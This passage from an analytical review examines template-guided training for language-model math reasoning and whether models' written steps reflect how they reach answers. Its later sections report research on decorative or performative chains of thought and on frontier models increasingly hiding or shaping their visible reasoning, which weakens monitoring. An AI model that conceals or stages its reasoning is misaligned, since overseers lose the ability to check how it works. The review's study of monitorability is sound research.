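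Templates may also help slightly without training. Without further training, Qwen3-32B solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts with templates, and 24 without them. If TemplateRL's scores did come from guided generation, part of its advantage could come from the prompts rather than the training.

### A reward only when guidance is present

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write short notes about a problem, called abstractions, and another to solve the problem with the notes in its prompt. It tested the trained solver with and without the notes. A note can be a technique, a useful fact or a warning about a common mistake. For a problem about sets of divisors of 2025, one note recommended representing each divisor by its prime exponents. The solver called this note "the cheatsheet", wrote each divisor as 3^a × 5^b, and worked out which exponents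 had to appear.

The researchers expected that ordinary rewards might teach the solver to ignore the notes, so they trained it on prompts with and without notes and gave no reward for solutions written without notes, even correct ones. They intended a penalty for drifting from the original model to keep the solver's behaviour on prompts without notes roughly as it was. The solver could then earn more reward only by doing better when it had notes.

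The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B without notes and then with them. The middle test consists of hard problems from the DeepScaleR collection.

| Training | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR, hard | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 33.8% → 36.3% | 20.2% → 22.1% | 86.4% → 78.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.9% → 34.9% | 21.7% → 21.9% | 86.4% → 82.0% |
| RLAD | 38.0% → 42.5% | 23.5% → 24.8% | 87.3% → 88.4% |

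Only the RLAD solver did better with notes on all three tests. On the AMC, notes lowered the original model's score by 8 points but raised the RLAD solver's by about 1. Without notes, the RLAD solver still did at least as well as the model with ordinary training, so it seems to have learned to use guidance without depending on it.

These notes are closer to hints than to solution templates, because the first model writes them for a particular problem. That model had also learned to write notes that helped this kind of solver, which may have contributed to the gain. A stronger solver may not need training to use such notes. The researchers hadn't trained o4-mini to do so, but its accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8% with notes from the small model.

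### ReasonFlux trains the planner

In ReasonFlux, one model plans the sequence of templates and a second model fills them in for the given problem. In the largest version, both started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and only the planner was trained further.

Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the planner on 15,000 examples based on the library. In each one, the planner had to produce a template's description and scope from its name and tags, which taught it what the library contained. The planner then wrote several sequences of templates for each problem in a training set. The second model used each sequence to solve that problem and some similar ones, and its average accuracy became the sequence's score. Including similar problems discourages sequences that happen to work on only one problem. Finally, the researchers used 10,000 pairs of sequences to train the planner to favour the higher-scoring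 one in each pair.

When the system solves a new problem, the planner reads the second model's result after each step and can revise the rest of the plan. The planner learns to choose templates that the second model can already use, rather than the second model learning to follow templates more closely.

ReasonFlux-32B scored 91.2% on MATH-500, up from 79.4% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct alone. On AIME 2024, averaged over 16 runs, it scored 56.7%, up from 16.5%. With 7-billion-parameter models, the AIME score rose from 13.3% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model to 36.7%.

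A 40-point gain on the AIME is far too large to be noise. But the system added the library, the trained planner and repeated exchanges between two models together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed. The starting model also wasn't a reasoning model. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size, scored 50.0% on the same test, so the advantage over free reasoning was much smaller.

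It isn't clear that ReasonFlux saves tokens either. Yang and colleagues report a lower "exploration cost" than for two rival methods, but they count exchanges between models for ReasonFlux, complete solutions for one rival and reasoning steps for the other. An exchange could be much longer than a reasoning step.

### Teaching the model to write its own template

*SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt by some of the same researchers to train a small model to use templates. They had stronger OpenAI models rewrite solutions as numbered steps, explaining the difficult steps in more detail and ending with a general method for similar problems. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 of these solutions. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 55.1% to 62.4%, compared with 57.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Further training on the stronger models' corrections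 of its mistakes raised accuracy to 70.2%.

However, the starting score is doubtful, because the later ReasonFlux comparison lists the same Qwen model at 82.6% on MATH-500, well above SuperCorrect's 70.2%. The general method also comes after the solution steps, so it can't guide them, though learning to write such summaries might still help.

#### Three stages of training with templates

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Structured Templates Facilitate LLMs in Tackling Harder Tasks?*, tried both absorbing templates and supplying them at use. They call their method SST, for Structured Solution Template. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and they proceeded in three stages:

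1. They fine-tuned the model on difficult problems whose solutions ended with a short template. Errors in the template counted more heavily than errors elsewhere, especially early in training.
2. They left the original model unchanged and trained a second small model to write a template for each problem. The template went in front of the problem in the prompt. For the hypotenuse of a right triangle, it was to square each leg, add the squares and take the square root.
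3. They had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions that began with a template, followed it and included a chance to revise it. They fine-tuned the original model on 3,843 of these, then used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard problems. The finished model writes its own template.

The table gives average accuracy. Dynamic En is the researchers' own test, which covers nonlinear dynamics in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

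| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Dynamic En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6% | 83.1% | 28.3% | 22.7% | 54.2% |
| Stage 1 | 80.2% | 84.8% | 27.7% | 23.8% | 53.7% |
| Stage 2, template in prompt | 73.8% | 82.6% | 32.7% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Stage 3, fine-tuning only | 82.6% | 79.8% | – | – | 48.3% |
| Stage 3, complete | 84.8% | 84.2% | 30.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% |

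The complete method gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on AIME 2024. But on both AIME exams, the highest score came from the original model with a template in its prompt. So on the hardest problems, training the model to write its own templates was no better than supplying them, and it took far more work.

#### Easy problems and hard ones

Yang and colleagues also propose a "Scaling Law by Difficulty", which states that training on many easy problems harms reasoning and training on hard ones improves it. They had a model generate up to 100,000 training problems from solution templates. The more of these they used for fine-tuning, the worse the trained model did on AIME 2024. GPT-4 compared new problems with the 1,000 originals that inspired them and rated most of the new ones easier. The researchers conclude that easy problems had taught the model to imitate patterns.

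The evidence that hard problems help is weaker. The score cited as support, 30.5% with about a fifth as much data, is for the complete method, which also includes templates and reinforcement learning. Stage 1, which used hard problems without reinforcement learning, scored slightly below the original model on AIME 2024.

The researchers' account of how templates in the prompt affect performance is inconsistent. They say these templates help most on easy problems and cite the 6.2-point gain on GSM8K, but that gain came from stage 3. In stage 2, where the template was in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 5 points, while the average output shrank from 1,250 tokens to 470. On the two AIME exams, accuracy rose by more than 4 points and length barely changed. Elsewhere, the researchers suggest that the model follows templates "blindly" on easy problems and reasons more actively on hard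 ones. That is plausible, but it is a guess based on accuracy and length.

### Is a 2-point gain on the AIME more than noise?

A gain of 2.2 points on a 30-problem test is about two-thirds of one problem. Yang and colleagues ran each model eight times, and the standard deviation between runs was 5.88 points for the original model and 2.60 for the trained one. The standard error of the difference is therefore

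√((5.88² + 2.60²) / 8) ≈ 2.3 points.

The gain is slightly smaller than its standard error, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. This range covers only chance differences between test runs, and training the model again might give a different result.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, give more reason for caution. They tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. The improvements reported for several newer models built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model all fell within the original model's variation. Changing the hardware alone moved one model's AIME score by as much as 8 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*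 (2025) warns that even two separate sets of five runs can differ on AIME 2025.

TemplateRL's AIME results are more vulnerable to this issue because its scores all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, which suggests a single run. A difference of five problems could be partly luck, and a difference of one is almost no evidence that one method is better.

GSM8K is a much larger test, and the 6.2-point gain there is nearly 20 times its standard error, but the templates may not have caused it. In a separate comparison, stage 1 fine-tuning without templates raised the score to 81.9%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. Adding templates to the same training lowered the score to 80.4%, or 80.9% with the extra weight on template errors.

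### Did the models follow the templates?

Higher accuracy after training could come from closer adherence to templates, better execution or more practice at mathematics. Qu and colleagues are unusual in checking adherence separately. They had o4-mini judge 200 pairs of notes and solutions on whether the solution closely followed the note. The trained solver's solutions matched a note more often when that note was in the prompt than when the prompt contained another note or none. Two solutions written with the same note were also more alike than two written with different notes.

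So the notes changed how the trained solver worked. But these comparisons are between prompts, not between the solver before and after training, so they don't show that training made it follow the notes more closely. The original solver may have followed them just as closely but carried them out less well.

TemplateRL partly built adherence into training by giving the model one action at a time, but the reward didn't depend on whether the model carried out that action. In one printed solution, the trained model writes that it will "give the next one-step thought", which sounds like the wording of an action prompt. The solution has the intended structure, but this didn't prevent a mistake in one of the steps. The problem has 12 scores, and after removing the highest and lowest, the model refers to the "remaining 11" instead of 10. It still reaches the right answer, 46.

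To build its training data, SST started with about 10,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and kept only those that followed the template closely and had the right answer. It reports the trained model's accuracy but not how often the model follows the templates it writes, so the reported results don't show whether the model learned to plan or just to begin its answers with something that looks like a plan.

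### Could this training weaken other abilities?

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to train their models to follow templates because they feared catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages abilities a model already has. They didn't test whether this would happen, but some of the later results are relevant.

SST provides the best evidence for the worry. After fine-tuning on solutions that opened with templates, and before reinforcement learning, the model scored 4 points higher on GSM8K but 3.3 points lower on MATH-500 and 5.9 points lower on Dynamic En. Reinforcement learning reversed both losses. The templates may not have caused them, since fine-tuning on fewer than 4,000 solutions of any kind can narrow the range of problems a model handles well. When the researchers removed the extra weight on template errors, the Dynamic En score was even lower, at 42.2%. If learning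 the templates had caused the losses, putting less emphasis on them should have raised the score.

RLAD is evidence against the worry, because its solver became slightly more accurate even without notes. TemplateRL's model also did better than the GRPO model outside mathematics, scoring 37.9% versus 31.3% on graduate-level science questions and 31.5% versus 25.4% on a set of games. Both of its scores were well above the untrained model's. However, the untrained model was already weak in these areas, so its scores had little room to fall.

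Rewarding a model for following a template might also reduce its accuracy in mathematics somewhat, as the small format reward did in the MathIF experiments. RLAD and TemplateRL don't show whether it would, because both rewarded correct answers and gave no extra reward for adherence.

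## Does a solution that looks compliant show that the template was used?

A solution can show every step of a template even if the model found its answer some other way. In a 2025 test, six open reasoning models followed rules about the form of their working 57% of the time in their answers, but only 16% of the time in their reasoning traces. Even when a trace matches a template, the steps may have had no effect on the answer. This is a problem for anyone who supplies a template to check how the model reaches its answers.

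### Three levels of compliance

Suppose a model receives the three-step template for a sum of 10 and a product of 21, and its answer shows y = 10 − x, a quadratic equation and the factors. That could mean any of the following:

1. *The write-up matches the template.* The answer shows the right steps, but the model may have found 3 and 7 by trying factor pairs in its trace and written up the substitution afterwards.
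2. *The trace matches the template.* The model also wrote out the substitution before answering. It may still have recognised 3 and 7 at once and filled in the algebra around them.
3. *The answer depends on the steps.* With a different quadratic equation in the trace, the model would have given a different answer.

The write-up can look very different from the trace. In the logarithm problem, a tidy solution followed thousands of tokens of unfocused reasoning. A write-up that matches the template is enough for a teacher who only wants a clear example of substitution, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached the solution.

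Even if the answer depends on the steps, the template may have made no difference, because the model might have chosen substitution anyway. Petrov and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out techniques that a model had already used unprompted. The equivalent check for a template is to measure how often the same steps appear in free chain-of-thought.

### Rules for the answer and rules for the trace

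Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, compared compliance in the write-up with compliance in the trace. They paired 300 questions with one rule each. A little over half of the questions were mathematics problems, from GSM8K, the AMC and the AIME, and the rest covered science and common sense. There were six kinds of rule:

- reason only in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end with an exact disclaimer
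- use JSON, a structured data format
- write entirely in capitals
- use no commas

A program marked each response as compliant or not, mostly by matching text, though it used a language-identification tool for the language rule. The score was the share of responses that complied. In one condition, the rule applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, the prompt required the model to write its reasoning in the answer and apply the rule there.

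Average compliance was 57.3% in the answer and 15.6% in the trace. The large Qwen3 model had the highest compliance in the answer, at 78.7%, but only 25.0% in the trace. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals.

Some of the trace scores overstate how much control the models had. Every model scored over 27% on the language rule, but the required language was English in 14 of the 52 cases, so a model that ignored the rule and always reasoned in English would still score 27%. DeepSeek-R1 got all 52 right, so it clearly switched languages when the rule required it.

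Other features of the test could make the trace scores too low. In the trace condition, the researchers told models only to format "your reasoning", which a model could take to mean the working shown in its answer. They also based the word limits on GPT-OSS-120B, which usually wrote the shortest traces, so the limits were tighter for the other models.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports a larger test of the same kind, which OpenAI ran on 13 reasoning models, including closed ones. No current frontier model followed the rules for its trace more than 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Compliance also fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning.

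Neither test included rules about the solution method. A good template helps a model solve a problem, while writing in capitals doesn't, so models may follow templates in their traces much more often than they follow these rules. But the gap between answer and trace is a good reason not to infer compliance in one from compliance in the other.

#### Two attempts to improve compliance

Kwon and colleagues first tried telling a model when its trace had broken the rule and letting it answer again. Compliance in the trace rose by an average of about 17 percentage points but stayed below 45% for every model. The second attempt could only raise the score, because models tried again only after failing to comply. Second traces were also often shorter, which made the word limit easier to meet.

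The other remedy was to fine-tune the model on traces that GPT-OSS-20B had written and the researchers had edited to follow the rules. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%.

For four of the six rules, a simple program edited the finished traces, for example by putting them into capitals, and left the reasoning unchanged. Training on these examples teaches a model to write traces that look right. The same could happen with templates if someone rewrote finished solutions under the template's headings.

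### Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether answers depend on the steps shown. By "rigidity" they mean that a model's answer stays the same whatever happens to its reasoning, which differs from the reasoning rigidity described earlier. Their test has four parts:

1. The model solves a problem step by step, and a program splits the solution into sentences.
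2. The program deletes one sentence, gives the model the problem and the remaining sentences, and asks for the answer. It does this for each sentence in turn.
3. The program gives the model the problem with only one of the sentences, again for each sentence in turn.
4. The program shuffles the sentences and asks for the answer again.

*Necessity* is the share of deletions that change the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of single sentences that are enough to recover the answer. The researchers call reasoning decorative when deleting steps rarely matters and the model does about as well without writing any. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table shows some results for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and deciding whether a film review is positive or negative.

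| Model | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 10.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 14.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 15.7% | 83.1% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 37.1% | 60.7% |
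| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 39.8% | 44.3% |

The other tasks were sorting news by topic and answering medical, common-sense and science questions. Claude Opus had a necessity of 15% or less on all six tasks. o4-mini had a necessity between 74% and 88% on five tasks but only 24% on the medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that models trained to reason with reinforcement learning are the exception.

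#### Why the high scores are doubtful

The sufficiency scores for o4-mini cast doubt on that exception. The review task had only two possible answers, so guessing would recover the original answer about half the time. But o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time, even though the prompt contained the whole review as well as the single sentence. It also recovered only 1.7% of answers to grade-school problems that it can normally solve from the question alone.

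The most likely explanation is that the program that reads the answers often couldn't find one in o4-mini's responses, perhaps because the model reached a token limit before giving one. A missing answer would probably count as a changed one, which would also inflate necessity. The researchers found a similar fault in their news task. After they fixed it, Claude's accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and its necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

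#### Why a removable step may still have been used

Low necessity scores have a different weakness, which the sum-and-product problem illustrates. Suppose the model writes:

y = 10 − x

x(10 − x) = 21

x² − 10x + 21 = 0

(x − 3)(x − 7) = 0

Deleting any one of these four lines still leaves enough to get 3 and 7, so necessity would be zero even if the model had used each line to work out the next. The prompt also repeats the problem, so a capable model could ignore the damaged solution and solve the problem again.

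Two independent routes to an answer are enough to make every step in a solution look decorative. If a solution contains two complete arguments, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so no single deletion changes the answer. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that having several routes could have this effect, but they overestimate the number needed when they argue that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would take at least 1,000, which they consider implausible.

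Kimi-K2.5's results show that the test can be misleading. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 96% with step-by-step reasoning and 2% without, yet deleting a step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The researchers call this scaffolding, in which writing steps helps but no particular step matters. Redundancy among the steps would produce the same pattern. The 2% may also be too low. In a later test without reasoning, Kimi scored 0% on the two-way review task, far below chance.

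Changing a step can be more informative than deleting it. If someone replaces 21 with 24 in the second line and removes the lines that follow, a model that relies on that line will answer 4 and 6. If it still answers 3 and 7, it either didn't use the line or corrected the mistake, and the next few sentences it writes may show which.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

Researchers can also look for the point where a model settles on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes three methods: reading the answer from the model's internal activity, interrupting the trace to force an answer, and having another model judge from the text so far. Only the first two can detect an answer the model hasn't yet written.

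*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) interrupted models from three families during their reasoning and found that the final answer usually settled after a single pivotal step. The models often continued to hedge and check, but this barely changed the answer's probability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models and found that the point where the answer settled internally matched the point where it appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps.

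This means that the last steps of a template are the easiest to include just for show. If a template ends with "check the result in the original equations", the model may write a line that looks like a check but could never have changed the answer. But a real check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the check was just for show.

### When a program can check every step

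Traces in ordinary language are hard to check for validity, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, with the dependencies between all quantities available to a program. They trained very small models (124 million parameters) on correct solutions of up to 15 operations.

Right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together on problems of that length, but on problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked only the calculations would have accepted them. Panda and colleagues also found right answers after wrong steps in their arithmetic study.

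The checks were strict enough to reject a trace that replaced one quantity with another equal to it by definition, which a teacher would probably accept. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counted, and wrong working had a fair chance of reaching the right answer. A model that always answered zero would have scored about 15%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on solutions to the wrong problems. These models never wrote a valid trace but still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length. Nearly all of the correct answers were on short problems, and accuracy fell to about 20% at 15 operations. Small models can evidently solve easy problems without relying on the content of what they write, so a template is least informative about how the model reached its answer on problems like the sum and product, where people can check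 the steps most easily.

### Do templates help people find mistakes?

One argument for templates is that they make a solution's steps easier to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* tested this with 50 people and six ways of presenting a solution, including templates from Buffer of Thoughts. GPT-5 wrote all the solutions, and the researchers kept only problems it had solved correctly in every format. They then added one error to some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

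| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct solutions | Ease of understanding, out of 5 | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, no extended reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 | 6% |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 | 22% |
| Most common of several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 | 22% |
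| Template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 | 14% |

Participants found the faulty step least often in the template format, which they also rated hardest to understand. The format did make the overall structure more visible, as participants noticed a change of approach in 64% of the template solutions, more than in any other format. However, they agreed least about which step was most important.

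These percentages seem to come from about 22 responses per format, with 21 correct for plain chain-of-thought and 12 of 23 correct for templates. That difference is too large to be chance alone, but the two formats weren't tested on the same problems. The researchers put errors into all six formats for arithmetic and logic problems, but only into the template format and the series of smaller problems for questions about facts from several documents. Those questions had much more text to read and may have been harder to check. However, people found 90.5% of the errors in the series of smaller problems even with these questions included, so the extra questions probably don't explain the whole difference.

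The participants also saw each template for the first time along with the solution, which gave them more to read. A teacher who had chosen the template would already know what should follow each step and might find a sign error sooner. Participants weren't asked to judge whether the model had followed the template, so the study doesn't measure how well people can do that.

### Newer models can show less, or show what the user asks for

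In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. AISI was writing about the oversight of AI agents, but the finding applies to templates too. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

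If a model can solve hard problems without writing out its working, a step missing from its written solution is weak evidence that it skipped the step. For example, it may have eliminated an unknown and solved the resulting quadratic internally, then written only "3 and 7". Counting the template steps in the trace would then give low adherence, even though the model might have used the whole method.

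As models gain control over their traces, matching steps also become weaker evidence that the template was used. When models could hardly shape their traces, a trace that followed a template was unlikely to be just for show. Newer models are better at following explicit requests about what the trace should contain, and a prompt to work through each template step in the reasoning is such a request. This control is still limited. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, models struggled to keep leaving out specified content over traces of tens of thousands of words, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use.

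With a thinking intervention, only the text that the model adds after the inserted steps can count as adherence.

Changing the template, as St Sauver did with LLaDA's plans, gives better evidence than reading the trace. If a problem gives the sum of two numbers as 10 and their product as 21, applying the steps for a sum and a difference leads to 15.5 and −5.5. A model that gives those numbers has almost certainly used the template, whatever its trace looks like. The correct answer, 3 and 7, is less informative, because a model that would follow a suitable template may have recognised that this one was wrong for the problem.
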